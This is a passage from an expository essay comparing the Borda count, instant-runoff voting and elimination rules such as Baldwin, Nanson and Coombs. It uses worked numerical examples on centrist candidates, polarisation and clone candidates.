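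Saari's argument is harder to defend in the 51–40–5–4 election, because Borda does not elect the majority winner. R is third and has no realistic chance of winning. Whether R's results should affect the choice between L and C depends on whether they are evidence of how much voters care about that choice.

### Can rankings show how strongly voters feel?

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), the economist Eric Maskin describes an election in which 45 per cent of voters rank *x*, *z*, *y* and 55 per cent rank *y*, *x*, *z*. With a hundred voters, *x* gets 145 points and *y* 110, so *x* wins although *y* has a majority of first preferences. If the 45 instead rank *x*, *y*, *z*, then *y* wins by 155 to 145, although no voter has changed their order of *x* and *y*. Maskin interprets the placing of *z* between *x* and *y* as suggesting a large gap between them, and argues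 that a voting rule may reasonably take this into account.

The argument starts with an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes the candidates. For any three levels of voter satisfaction (high, middle and low), the observer must regard every assignment of the levels to *x*, *y* and *z* as equally likely, an assumption called exchangeability. The gap between *x* and *y* is the full distance from high to low if *z* has the middle level, and only part of that distance otherwise. So, on average, voters who rank *z* between *x* and *y* care more about the difference between *x* and *y* than voters who rank *z* first or last.

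This establishes only that the gap is larger on average, whereas Borda gives it exactly twice the weight. Maskin derives the factor of two from symmetry. Suppose a third of voters rank *x*, *y*, *z*, a third *z*, *x*, *y* and a third *y*, *z*, *x*. A rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must declare a tie, because any reason for putting *x* above *y* would also be a reason for putting *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*. Two-thirds of voters place *x* one rank above *y*, and one-third place *y* two ranks above *x*. For a tie, one two-rank preference must cancel two one-rank preferences. The weight therefore comes from treating voters and candidates equally, not from evidence of how strongly people feel.

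The inference is less secure in a polarised electorate, where an observer usually knows a good deal about the candidates. Suppose that in the 51–40–5–4 example L stands at 0, C at 0.5 and R at 1, with every voter at or very near their favourite's position. If voters' dissatisfaction is proportional to their distance from the winner, L is slightly better than C, with a total of 44.5 against 45.5. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of distance, C is much better, with a total of 22.75 against 42.25 for L. Borda's choice of C is a good guess if people mind a distant winner disproportionately, but the ballots are identical in both cases, so an observer can't tell from them whether people do.

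Nitzan and Nitzan raise a related objection in *Balancing Democracy*, that the utilities implied by Borda are arbitrary because they depend only on rank and are assumed to be the same for every voter. But they think ignoring intensity does harm too, and propose a way to compare that harm with the harm of overriding a majority. When majority rule and Borda disagree about two candidates, the harm of majority rule is the Borda winner's lead in points divided by that candidate's total points. The harm of Borda is the majority's lead in votes divided by the size of the majority.

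In the 51–40–5–4 election, the cost of majority rule is 3/109, or 2.8 per cent, and the cost of Borda is 2/51, or 3.9 per cent, so the comparison slightly favours L. In Maskin's example with 45 and 55 per cent, the cost of majority rule is 35/145, or 24 per cent, and the cost of Borda is 10/55, or 18 per cent, so the same test favours overriding the majority. Nitzan and Nitzan conclude that majority rule has the lower expected cost overall. But their method also ranks plurality voting above majority rule, so anyone who thinks plurality does badly with a split field has reason to doubt that the method weighs the costs correctly.

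### Maskin's characterisation of Borda

Maskin's main theorem is about which rules can take account of intensity in this limited way. The economist Kenneth Arrow had required that society's ranking of *x* and *y* depend only on how each voter orders those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maskin relaxes this condition so that the ranking may also depend on how many candidates each voter places between *x* and *y*, but on nothing else about the other candidates.

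The theorem adds several other conditions. The rule must produce a ranking for every possible electorate, treat all voters alike and treat all candidates alike. A candidate who rises relative to a rival on some ballots must not fall relative to that rival in the result, and must move ahead if the two were tied. Maskin needs this assumption only for electorates in which every voter ranks one of the two first. A continuity condition excludes isolated exceptions at the boundary between one result and another. Finally, if separate groups of voters each produce the same ranking without ties, the candidate at the top of that ranking must also come top when the groups vote together. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies all the conditions.

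IRV satisfies all of them except the relaxed independence condition, as the centre squeeze shows. In the original 100-voter example, suppose the 38 voters who rank R, C, L switch to C, L, R. C is still one place above L on each of these ballots, so the condition requires their relative order to stay the same. But IRV, which previously elected L, now elects C with 58 first preferences. Under Borda, C leads L by 25 points both before and after the change.

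Majority rule also satisfies every condition except the requirement to produce a ranking for every electorate. It fails that one because majorities can run in a cycle, but they don't when preferences are single-peaked on a left-right line. In the elections discussed here, the theorem therefore gives a reason to prefer Borda to IRV, but not to majority rule.

The condition about separate groups is essential with three candidates. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules that satisfy the relaxed independence condition and the other standard requirements but are far from Borda. Maskin's proof also relies on treating the electorate as a continuum, but *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version for finitely many voters and more than three candidates. All of these results concern rules that rank every candidate.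 According to Maskin, it is an open question whether a similar theorem holds in general for rules that only select a winner.

Foley and Maskin credit the Borda count with taking account of how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another and with always producing a winner. They recommend electing the Condorcet winner instead because they consider Borda vulnerable to strategic voting.

### Blocking polarising candidates

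Another argument for Borda concerns which candidates it prevents from winning. *Election methods and political polarization* (Barbaro, 2025) divides the electorate into three groups. Supporters rank candidate A first, "despisers" rank A last, and moderates may rank the candidates in any order. Supporters and despisers each make up less than half the electorate but outnumber the moderates, and no two groups have the same ranking. These conditions allow eight kinds of electorate, apart from relabelling.

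Barbaro calls a candidate polarising if some voters rank that candidate first and others last. A consensus candidate is one whom nobody ranks last. In two of the eight electorates, A and B are polarising and C is a consensus candidate whom only the moderates rank first, as in the contest between L, R and C. IRV always eliminates C because C has the fewest first preferences, while Borda always elects C because neither wing has a majority. More generally, Barbaro shows that a consensus candidate in any of the eight electorates is the Condorcet winner and can't lose under Borda.

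Barbaro's first theorem shows that whenever a polarising candidate wins under Borda, a polarising candidate also wins under plurality voting and, if a Condorcet winner exists, under a method that elects that winner. The reverse isn't true, so Borda sometimes blocks polarising candidates when the other two methods don't.

Borda's advantage over plurality is substantial, but its advantage over the Condorcet method is more debatable. Where a Condorcet winner exists, Borda and the Condorcet method differ on this test in only one of the eight electorates, Barbaro's profile 2.

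| Group | Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of A | 42 | A | B | C |
| Despisers of A | 42 | B | C | A |
| Moderates | 16 | A | C | B |

B wins the Borda count with 126 points, against 116 for A and 58 for C, even though 58 voters, including all of the moderates, rank A first. In general, B wins in this profile when the supporters' share is greater than 2 minus four times the despisers' share. A always has more than half of the first preferences because the despisers are less than half of voters, so the additional polarising candidate whom Borda blocks always has an outright majority. In *Electoral Methods and Political Polarization*, an earlier draft of the article, Barbaro (2024) notes that a polarising candidate can win under Condorcet-consistent rules only with an absolute majority of first preferences. This holds whenever there is a Condorcet winner.

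Of the 100 voters, 42 rank A last and only 16 rank B last, which a Borda supporter can fairly cite in the rule's favour. But the result is a success for Borda only to someone who already thinks that keeping out a divisive candidate can justify overruling 58 per cent of voters.

When there is no Condorcet winner, the case for Borda doesn't depend on overriding a first-preference majority. In an example from Barbaro, 48 per cent of voters (supporters) rank the candidates A, B, C; 40 per cent (despisers) rank them B, C, A; and 12 per cent (moderates) rank them C, A, B. Majorities therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A wins under plurality and under Condorcet-consistent rules that discard the narrowest majority, while Borda elects B. Although 60 per cent of voters prefer A to B, the cycle means that any winner would lose to another candidate head-to-head.

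### Changing the value of second place

Barbaro's second theorem concerns points systems in general. Let a first place be worth 1 point, a second place λ and a last place 0. Plurality has λ = 0, and Borda is equivalent to λ = 1/2. If a points system elects a non-polarising candidate in one of the eight electorates, any system with a higher λ does too. Raising λ adds more to the non-polarising winner's score than to a polarising rival's, because more voters rank the non-polarising candidate second.

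In the original 100-voter example, C gets 20 + 80λ points, L gets 42 + 11λ and R gets 38 + 9λ. C overtakes R when λ reaches about 0.25, and L when it reaches about 0.32. Borda uses λ = 1/2, which is above both thresholds. Nauru's variant of Borda is equivalent to λ = 1/4 with three candidates. Under that system L would win, and C would come last despite being the Condorcet winner. A rule that counts second preferences therefore elects C only if it gives them enough weight.

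Setting λ at 1 gives anti-plurality voting, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places. In Barbaro's model, it cannot elect a polarising candidate. But if 90 voters ranked L, C, R and 10 ranked R, C, L, it would elect C, whom nobody ranked first. Borda's value of 1/2 is the highest at which a candidate whom everyone ranks second can never beat a rival whom a majority rank first. Barbaro does not recommend anti-plurality voting and doubts that it would gain political support.

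The model has only three candidates, and voters rank them sincerely. Barbaro states that the main results also hold with more candidates but doesn't include the demonstration, and he leaves strategic voting to later research. He also acknowledges that the results are less persuasive when the three groups are nearly equal in size. A candidate who counts as non-polarising under the definitions may then be ranked last by almost a third of the electorate.

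## Does Borda favour the middle of the electorate or the middle of the candidate list?

A candidate's Borda total is the sum of their head-to-head votes, so it depends on who else is running. In the contests between L, C and R, the middle candidate had one rival on each side. When most of the candidates are on one side of the median voter, Borda can elect someone closer to the middle of the candidates instead of the candidate nearest that voter.

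### A lopsided field of three

Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and three candidates stand at 0.40 (A), 0.65 (B) and 0.95 (E). A is the centrist, 0.10 from the median voter, while B is 0.15 away. Voters prefer the nearer of any two candidates, so their preferences divide at the midpoints, which are 0.525 for A and B, 0.675 for A and E, and 0.80 for B and E. This gives four groups of voters, each with a different ranking.

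| Voters' positions | Share | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.525 | 52.5% | A | B | E |
| 0.525 to 0.675 | 15% | B | A | E |
| 0.675 to 0.80 | 12.5% | B | E | A |
| 0.80 to 1 | 20% | E | B | A |

IRV elects A at once, with 52.5 per cent of first preferences. The Borda points per voter are:

- A: 2 × 0.525 + 0.15 = 1.20
- B: 2 × 0.275 + 0.725 = 1.275
- E: 2 × 0.20 + 0.125 = 0.525

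B wins under Borda, although a majority ranks A first. E comes last under both rules but decides the Borda result. If E withdrew, A would beat B by 52.5 to 47.5. If E stood at 0.05 instead of 0.95, A would win with 1.30 points to B's 1.125.

Here, ranking a third candidate between two others does not indicate a large gap between those two, contrary to Maskin's interpretation. Every voter to the right of 0.65 is closer to B than to A by exactly 0.25, and every voter to the left of 0.40 is closer to A by the same amount. But Borda counts B's advantage over A twice for voters between 0.675 and 0.80, because they rank E between B and A. The average distance from voter to winner is 0.2725 with B, Borda's choice, and 0.26 with A. A also has the smaller average squared distance.

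### How strongly the candidate list pulls

With evenly spread voters, the effect of the field has a simple formula. Take two neighbouring candidates at *x* and *y*, with *x* on the left. Let *l* be the number of other candidates to the left of both and *r* the number to the right of both. Against each candidate further right, *y* gets (*y* − *x*)/2 more of the vote than *x* does, because the halfway point is that much further along the line. Against each candidate further left, *x* gets (*y* − *x*)/2 more than *y*. Head to head, *y* leads *x* by 1 − *x* − *y*, which is negative if *x* is ahead. So *y*'s Borda lead per voter is

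1 − *x* − *y* + (*r* − *l*)(*y* − *x*)/2.

The first part, 1 − *x* − *y*, favours whichever of the two is closer to the median voter. The rest favours whichever is on the more crowded side. For A and B the sum is −0.05 + 0.125 = 0.075, which is B's winning margin. E's exact position doesn't matter, as long as E is to the right of B.

A candidate exactly at the median has more protection. Setting *x* to ½ turns the formula into (*y* − ½)(*r* − *l* − 2)/2. The median candidate therefore wins if the numbers of rivals on the two sides differ by no more than two, ties with the nearest rival on the crowded side if they differ by three, and loses if they differ by four or more. The rivals' distances from the median don't affect these results.

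Borda's pull towards the middle of the candidate list disappears if candidates fill the line. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space*, proved that when every position on an unbounded line is available, the Borda winner is the median voter's position. A voter prefers a position to *x* if it is closer to their own, and the positions they prefer form a stretch twice as long as their distance from *x*. The Borda winner is the position that minimises the total length of these stretches across all voters, which is the median. Removing the options at one end moves the winner towards the other end. Feld and Grofman conclude that people should use Borda only where the set of alternatives is "unambiguously defined". A committee choosing between three fixed sites for a school might meet that condition, but an election with open nominations doesn't.

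### Four near-copies of an extreme candidate

A larger imbalance can defeat even a candidate at the exact median. Suppose M is at 0.5 and four others, E1 to E4, are very close together just above 0.9, with E1 nearest the centre. M beats each of them by about 70 to 30, since the halfway points are all just above 0.7. Between any two of the four, about 90 per cent of voters prefer the one nearer the centre, because those voters are to the left of both. The next table gives the pairwise votes each candidate receives per voter, using shares rounded to 70, 30, 90 and 10 per cent.

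| Candidate | Against M | Against the other E candidates | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | – | 4 × 0.7 (all four) | 2.8 |
| E1 | 0.3 | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 | 3.0 |
| E2 | 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 | 2.2 |
| E3 | 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 | 1.4 |
| E4 | 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 | 0.6 |

E1 wins under Borda, but M wins under IRV in the first round, with 70 per cent of first preferences. E1 has 20 per cent, E4 has 10, and E2 and E3 have almost none.

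This result also shows that the middle two-thirds of the line, which is an exclusion zone for IRV when voters are evenly spread, isn't one for Borda, since M stands inside it and the winner stands outside. A Borda exclusion zone would have to reach both ends of the line. It must contain 0.5, because a candidate there beats any single opponent. But four candidates on one side of M defeat M wherever on that side they stand, so if the zone stopped short of either end, all four could stand outside it at that end. The IRV guarantee still holds when more extremists stand, because they only divide the extremists' first preferences. Under Borda, each extra extremist is another opponent whom E1 beats by 90 to 10 but M beats by only 70 to 30.

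### Independence of clones

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) gives the standard definition of this problem. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one of them never changes whether the winner comes from the group or, if not, which outsider wins. E1 to E4 nearly meet the definition of clones, since only the few voters near 0.7 rank M between them.

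Plurality voting fails the test because clones split their supporters. Tideman recalls running for class treasurer at 12 against Michelle and also nominating her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Borda has the opposite problem, because a clone can help the candidate it resembles.

If everyone ranks a new candidate *b*₂ directly below *b*, then *b* gains a point from every voter, but a rival *a* gains one only from voters who prefer *a* to *b*. The margin between them therefore shifts towards *b* by the number of voters who prefer *b* to *a*. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives an example in which *a* beats *b* by 62 votes to 38. After *b*₂ enters, *a* has 124 points and *b* has 138.

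Enough such clones can overturn any majority short of unanimity. If a share *p* of voters prefers *b* to *a*, then *b* needs more than 1/*p* − 2 clones to overtake *a*. One clone is enough when *p* is 38 per cent, and nine are enough when it is 10 per cent.

The trick depends on voters agreeing about which clone is best. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014), in *Cloning in Elections*, proved that if all voters rank the clones in the same order, cloning can make a candidate at least a joint Borda winner unless every voter prefers the same rival to that candidate. If voters can't tell the clones apart and rank them at random, each clone gets on average half the votes against each of the others. Cloning a candidate then helps against a rival only if the candidate already beats that rival head to head. In the example with M, each of the four would average 0.3 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.8 points, and M would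 win easily. E1 succeeds because 90 per cent of voters are on the same side of the group and agree that E1 is the least extreme.

So a party that wants to exploit Borda needs a running mate whom voters recognise as slightly worse than its main candidate, not an equal. Clones of a different candidate may also help the party. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, three voters rank *a*, *c*, *b*, *d* and a fourth ranks *d*, *c*, *b*, *a*, so *a* beats *c* by 9 points to 8. Replacing *b* with three clones of *b* gives *c* 16 points and *a* 15, however the voters order the clones.

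### Why clones don't affect IRV

When IRV eliminates a clone while others in its group remain, its ballots all pass to them and the outsiders' totals don't change. The number of clones also doesn't affect which ballots the group receives from an eliminated outsider. Once only one clone is left, it and the outsiders therefore have the same totals as if the other clones had never stood. Tideman used this argument to show that IRV is independent of clones, apart from complications over ties. If 28 voters rank *a* first, 34 rank its clone first and 38 rank *b* first, plurality elects *b*, but IRV eliminates *a* and passes the 28 ballots to the clone, who wins by 62 to 38.

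Freeman, Brill and Conitzer considered rules that repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest points, under any points system. They found that only the rule based on first preferences satisfies an independence-of-clones condition, so counting in rounds isn't enough on its own.

IRV's guarantee covers only exact clones, and real candidates are never quite exact clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) proves that with four or more candidates, the guarantee doesn't strictly extend to near-clones, however few voters separate them.

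In practice IRV still meets the independence condition more often than Borda. Delemazure examined the complete rankings from 1,070 Scottish local elections, in which parties often nominate several candidates because each contest fills several seats. None contained exact clones, but many had pairs of candidates whom at least 80 per cent of voters ranked next to each other, nearly all from the same party. Delemazure treated each contest as a single-winner election and found that the condition held for 94 per cent of these pairs under IRV and 84 per cent under Borda. The gap could be wider if parties chose their candidates to exploit Borda, which the Scottish parties weren't trying to do.

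### Can the other side add candidates too?

Defenders of Borda can answer that if one camp nominates extra candidates, the other will do the same. John Q (2004), in *The Borda voting system is fatally defective*, examines this reply using an example with 60 Red voters and 40 Blue voters. The single Red candidate would beat a single Blue one, but if the Blues add a second, slightly weaker candidate, their leading candidate wins. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, the leading Blue gets 140 points, the Red 120 and the second Blue 40. A second Red candidate restores the Red victory, but the Blues can then nominate more, and John Q sees no natural end to the process.

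Suppose everyone ranks their own party's candidates above the other's and agrees on the order within each party. With *s* Red and *t* Blue candidates, the leading Red then beats the leading Blue by 60*s* − 40*t* points, so each party's strength is its number of voters multiplied by its number of candidates. Against two Reds, a third Blue candidate produces a tie and a fourth gives the leading Blue the win. The majority can reply by adding candidates of its own. This works if both parties can field equal numbers, and a 60–40 majority can still win when somewhat outnumbered. It fails if the minority is better at recruiting candidates or registers them just before nominations close.

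Matching nominations between the two wings doesn't necessarily protect a centrist. Suppose that in the original 100-voter example, L's party adds a candidate whom everyone ranks directly below L. L gains 100 points and C gains 58, so L, who had trailed C by 25, wins by 195 to 178. If R's party then does the same, L still wins, with 248 points to C's 240 and R's 232. C wins again, by 340 to L's 290, if C's party also adds a second candidate. Equal numbers of candidates from every party preserve the original result, but in a polarised electorate the centrist may have the smallest party and the fewest potential candidates.

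With evenly spread voters, a rough balance between the numbers of candidates on the two sides is enough. If just two candidates stood on the left, M would beat the four candidates near 0.9, because the numbers on the two sides would differ by only two.

### Can parties or primaries limit the field?

Another reply is to allow each party only one candidate. Brian Weatherson, commenting on John Q's post, attributed this idea from memory to the philosopher Michael Dummett, and objected that a faction could set up several parties with the same aims. The limit works where registering a party is difficult enough to prevent that. But it would not exclude any of A, B and E, who could easily belong to three real parties, two of them on the right.

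Primaries can also reduce a group of clones to one candidate before the main election. *Obvious Independence of Clones* points out that this requires someone to identify the clones before anyone votes, and a rule that stops losers of the primary from running anyway. Tideman notes that parties also deny the full electorate a choice among similar candidates this way. John Q argues that any restriction on who can stand effectively becomes a first round of voting. If so, a centrist's chances depend partly on who votes in that round, and a primary confined to one camp's supporters may not choose the candidate nearest the median voter.

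### Changing the scores instead

Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, calls Dummett one of the major advocates of using Borda in real elections, but Dummett accepted part of the objection. In *The Borda count and agenda manipulation* (Dummett, 1998), he wrote that strategic use of clones is "not greatly to be feared" but exposes a defect. Borda treats every step down a ballot as equally large, which penalises candidates unlike the others. Dummett proposed two ways of adjusting the size of the steps to reflect how dissimilar voters seem to find the candidates. These adjustments often but not always undo the effect of an added clone, and he questioned whether a rule should undo it completely.

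The economist Klaus Nehring proposes a different repair in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (2018). He describes adding slightly inferior versions of a project to a list of options, such as the same project with a few pennies thrown away. Voters' rankings of these versions add no information about the original choice, yet adding enough of them will reverse any majority under Borda. Nehring therefore weights each head-to-head contest by the opponent's share of first preferences, so an opponent whom nobody ranks first has no effect.

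If a contest with oneself counts as half a vote, this rule gives M about 0.56 and E1 about 0.40, so M wins. But in the lopsided field of three, B still beats A, by 0.547 to 0.542. E isn't a clone there and is the first choice of a fifth of the voters, so the contests with E still carry substantial weight. Nehring defends such results, arguing that if A and B are almost tied head to head, B's better showing against a third candidate can reasonably decide between them. Someone who wants the candidate closest to the median voter has no reason to accept that argument.

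The weighting also means that a candidate can lose because voters ranked them higher, which cannot happen under ordinary Borda. Suppose E's supporters, a fifth of the voters, all move B above E, so that they rank B first, E second and A third. E now has no first preferences and so no weight, which leaves only the contest between A and B. A wins it by 52.5 to 47.5, whereas B would have won if those voters had kept E first.

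## Is it elimination that removes the centrist?

IRV eliminates candidates in rounds and compares them by first preferences, whereas the Borda count tallies the ballots once and uses every rank. Either difference might explain why C loses the 100-voter example under IRV and wins it under Borda. To find out which does, we can keep the rounds and change the score that decides who is eliminated.

### Other ways to eliminate candidates

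Baldwin's rule eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores for those who remain, and repeats. Nanson's rule is older and faster, and eliminates everyone with a below-average Borda score in each round. The Coombs rule eliminates the candidate with the most last places. Bottom-two runoff takes the two candidates with the fewest first preferences and eliminates the one who loses head to head. These rules give the following results in the 100-voter example.

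| Rule | Out first | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | C | 20 first preferences | L beats R, 53 to 47 |
| Baldwin | R | 85 Borda points | C beats L, 58 to 42 |
| Nanson | L and R | 95 and 85 points, against an average of 100 | C is the only one left |
| Coombs | R | 53 last places, against 47 for L and none for C | C beats L, 58 to 42 |
| Bottom-two runoff | R | loses to C, 62 to 38 | C beats L, 58 to 42 |

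Four of the five elimination rules elect C. Plurality voting, which has no elimination rounds, puts C last. So in this example C loses because a rule relies on first preferences, not because it eliminates candidates in rounds.

Bottom-two runoff is the smallest change to IRV. Bristow-Johnson (2023) proposes it in *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose*, crediting the idea to Rob LeGrand. The proposal responds to the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, where IRV eliminated the Condorcet winner. Ballots transfer as they do under IRV, and first preferences still determine which two candidates are at risk, but the one who loses head to head is eliminated. A Condorcet winner can therefore be in the bottom two in every round and still survive, because no opponent beats them head to head.

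In *Total Vote Runoff*, Foley (2023) proposes what is in effect Baldwin's rule for American elections, an idea he credits to correspondence with Maskin. It keeps the instant-runoff rounds but uses the whole ballot to decide who is eliminated. Goto and Nakada (2026) report in *Recursive Borda Aggregation* that the University of Melbourne has used Baldwin's and Nanson's rules, as did the city of Marquette, Michigan, until the complexity of the count led to repeal in 1933.

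All these rules face a political objection. McCune and Wilson point out that in a three-candidate election, IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner only when that candidate has the fewest first preferences. Any rule that corrects the result must therefore elect the candidate who came last in the first round, and McCune and Wilson doubt that voters would often tolerate this.

### Why Borda elimination spares the Condorcet winner

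Suppose *n* voters each rank all *k* candidates. Each ballot gives out 0 + 1 + … + (*k* − 1) = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 points, so the average candidate gets *n*(*k* − 1)/2. A candidate's Borda score also equals their total votes across all head-to-head contests. A Condorcet winner gets more than *n*/2 votes in each of *k* − 1 contests, so their Borda score is above the average of *n*(*k* − 1)/2.

A Condorcet winner's Borda score is therefore always above average, and so never the lowest. This means that neither Nanson's rule nor Baldwin's eliminates the Condorcet winner. The Condorcet winner still beats everyone who remains after each elimination, so the same argument applies in every round until nobody else is left.

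A rule that decides each elimination from Borda scores alone would sometimes remove a Condorcet winner if it ever eliminated a candidate with an above-average score. This is because, as Goto and Nakada prove, any such candidate could be the Condorcet winner in another election with the same proportions between the Borda scores. They also report a 1973 result by Smith that, among rules that eliminate by a points score, only those using Borda's points always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one.

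Recalculating the scores also corrects Borda's weakness in lopsided fields. With candidates at 0.40, 0.65 and 0.95 and voters spread evenly, plain Borda elects the one at 0.65, but only because the candidate at 0.95 is running. Baldwin's rule eliminates the candidate at 0.95 first, and the centrist at 0.40 then wins by 52.5% to 47.5%.

The centrist also needs the eliminations to win when M is at the median and four nearly identical candidates, E1 to E4, are just above 0.9. E1 leads M under Borda by 3.0 points per voter to 2.8. Baldwin's rule eliminates E4 first, which lowers E1's score by 0.9 points and M's by only 0.7, so they are level at 2.1. After E3 is eliminated too, M leads by 1.4 to 1.2, and M eventually beats E1 by 70 to 30.

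Elimination can also defeat a compromise candidate. In the election where 51 voters rank L first, 40 rank R first and nine rank C first, Borda elects C by 109 points to L's 106. Baldwin's rule eliminates R, who has 85 points, and L then beats C by 51 votes to 49. *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* (2011) notes that both rules satisfy the majority criterion, meaning that a candidate whom most voters rank first always wins. L is the centrist here by the median definition, so the elimination rounds help the centrist and defeat C, whom nobody ranks last.

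### Coombs on a line

Grofman and Feld prove that the Coombs rule always elects the Condorcet winner if preferences are single-peaked and voters rank sincerely. On a line, only the two outermost candidates can be last on a ballot. If the median voter's favourite has rivals on both sides, nobody ranks that favourite last. If the favourite is at one end of the line, the median voter and everyone further towards that end rank the candidate at the opposite end last. These voters are a majority, so the rule eliminates the candidate they rank last. In both cases, the median voter's favourite survives the round.

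Grofman and Feld's example shows the difference. Its voters are evenly spread, its candidates are at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91, and IRV eliminates the centrist. Under Coombs, the two outermost candidates tie for the most last places. If the one at 9 is eliminated, 60 per cent of voters then rank the candidate at 91 last, so that candidate goes next. The candidates at 29 and 71 now tie for the most last places, and whichever is eliminated, the centrist beats the other by 60.5 to 39.5. The transfers that eliminated the centrist under IRV do no harm here, because they add no last places to the centrist's total.

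Tomlinson and colleagues note that when voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, every interval centred on 0.5 is an exclusion zone under Coombs, as it is under any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. Under IRV, such an interval must cover at least the middle two-thirds to be an exclusion zone.

The Coombs guarantee depends on the ballots fitting a line, though. Suppose that 44 of 100 voters rank C first, 16 rank C second and 40 rank C last, while L and R share the other places equally. C beats each of them by 52 to 48. Coombs eliminates C, who has 40 last places while L and R have 30 each, but IRV and Baldwin's rule both elect C. These ballots don't fit a line with C in the middle, because 40 voters rank C last.

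Grofman and Feld point out that during the Vietnam War, some American hawks wanted all-out war but preferred withdrawal to a limited war, so they ranked both extremes above the middle. They show that if all voters had preferences of this shape, IRV would always elect the Condorcet winner and Coombs might not. But they consider such preferences much rarer than single-peaked ones. They also note that Coombs can eliminate a Condorcet winner when voters and candidates differ on two dimensions.

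Some evidence from real ballots supports Coombs. Grofman and Feld cite a study by Chamberlin and colleagues of five American Psychological Association elections. Incomplete rankings were filled in under two different assumptions, giving ten test elections. Coombs elected the Condorcet winner in all ten, IRV in eight and plurality in five. However, the comparison assumes that voters would have ranked the candidates the same way under each rule. Coombs gives voters an obvious reason to bury a strong rival, or rank them insincerely low, because it eliminates the candidate with the most last places. Grofman and Feld accept that burying is a more natural tactic than those that work under IRV, and so probably more common.

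### Polarising candidates and elimination

Barbaro compares elimination rules with single counts in his eight types of polarised electorate. A is a polarising candidate in all eight. The next table shows how many of the eight elect a non-polarising candidate. "Sometimes" means the result depends on the groups' sizes.

| Rule | Always | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 2 | 5 |
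| IRV | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Borda | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Baldwin | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Fewest last places, single count | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Coombs | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The counts for Baldwin and Coombs each differ from Barbaro's in one electorate. He lists A as the winner under Baldwin's rule whenever the majorities form a cycle, but A can lose. If 30 voters rank A, B, C, 45 rank B, C, A and 25 rank C, A, B, then A has the lowest Borda score, with 85 points, and is eliminated first. B, who is not polarising, then beats C. He also lists B as the winner under Coombs in his profile 2, but A can win there. If 44 voters rank A, B, C, 40 rank B, C, A and 16 rank A, C, B, then C has the most last places and is eliminated, and A beats B by 60 to 40.

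In the two electorates with a centre squeeze, IRV always eliminates the consensus candidate, while Baldwin and Coombs always elect them. All three rules eliminate candidates in rounds, so the difference must come from the score that decides who is eliminated.

Adding elimination rounds to a count of first preferences can help or hurt the centrist. Suppose 42 voters rank A, B, C, 40 rank B, C, A and 18 rank C, B, A. Plurality elects A, whom 58 voters rank last. IRV eliminates C, whose votes pass to B, and B, a consensus candidate, wins by 58 to 42. However, when the majority preferences form a cycle, a non-polarising candidate can win under plurality but never under IRV.

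Polarising candidates win more often when Borda scores are used to eliminate candidates in rounds than under the plain Borda count. Suppose 42 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, another 42 rank them B, C, A, and 16 rank them A, C, B. The plain Borda count elects B. Baldwin's rule, which eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score in each round, removes C and then elects A over B by 58 votes to 42.

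Barbaro treats Baldwin's and Nanson's rules as one, although they can give different results when majority preferences form a cycle. If 40 voters rank A, B, C, 45 rank B, C, A and 15 rank C, A, B, the Borda scores are 95 for A, 130 for B and 75 for C. Baldwin's rule eliminates only C, and the polarising A then beats B by 55 to 45. Nanson's rule also eliminates A, whose score is below the average of 100, so B wins. The result can therefore depend on how many candidates are eliminated in a round as well as on their scores.

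Barbaro finds that elimination makes "no positive contribution" to keeping polarising candidates out. That is a fair summary of his eight electorates, but they have only three candidates, and his test counts a polarising winner as a failure even when a majority ranks that candidate first. With candidates at 0.40, 0.65 and 0.95, elimination by Borda score lets the centrist win. The evidence therefore doesn't support blaming elimination itself for the centre squeeze. Elimination can help or hurt a centrist, depending on the score used to eliminate candidates and on what "centrist" means.

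### When gaining votes loses the election

Counting in rounds does have its own fault, which is that a candidate can lose because some voters ranked them higher. Suppose L has 36 first preferences, R has 33 and C has 31, and all L and R voters rank C second. IRV eliminates C, whose ballots split 18 to L and 13 to R, and L wins by 54 to 46. If three of R's supporters rank L first instead, L has 39, C has 31 and R has 30. IRV then eliminates R, and C beats L by 61 to 39.

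Baldwin's rule, unlike plain Borda, is also subject to monotonicity paradoxes. However, Smaoui, Lepelley and Moyouwou (2016), in *Borda elimination rule and monotonicity paradoxes in three-candidate elections*, find that eliminating by Borda score avoids them better than IRV or Coombs does. Eliminating everyone at or below the average score, instead of only the lowest scorer, also helps to avoid them. But *Comparing Two Ways for Eliminating Candidates in Three-Alternative Elections* finds that, across points systems in general, this makes a Condorcet winner less likely to be elected.

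A Condorcet winner who moves up some ballots is still the Condorcet winner. Baldwin's rule, Nanson's rule and bottom-two runoff can therefore penalise a winner for gaining support only when the original election had no Condorcet winner, which is rare when voters rank candidates by their distance on a line. In the IRV example, this fault benefits the centrist, C, so it is not a bias against centrists.

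## What happens when voters leave candidates out or rank them insincerely?

Nearly all the ballots in the examples so far rank every candidate in the voter's true order of preference. Real voters often rank only one or two candidates, and some rank candidates insincerely to influence the result. Either practice can make a centrist win or lose, depending on the voting rule and on which voters do it.

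### Scoring a ballot that stops early

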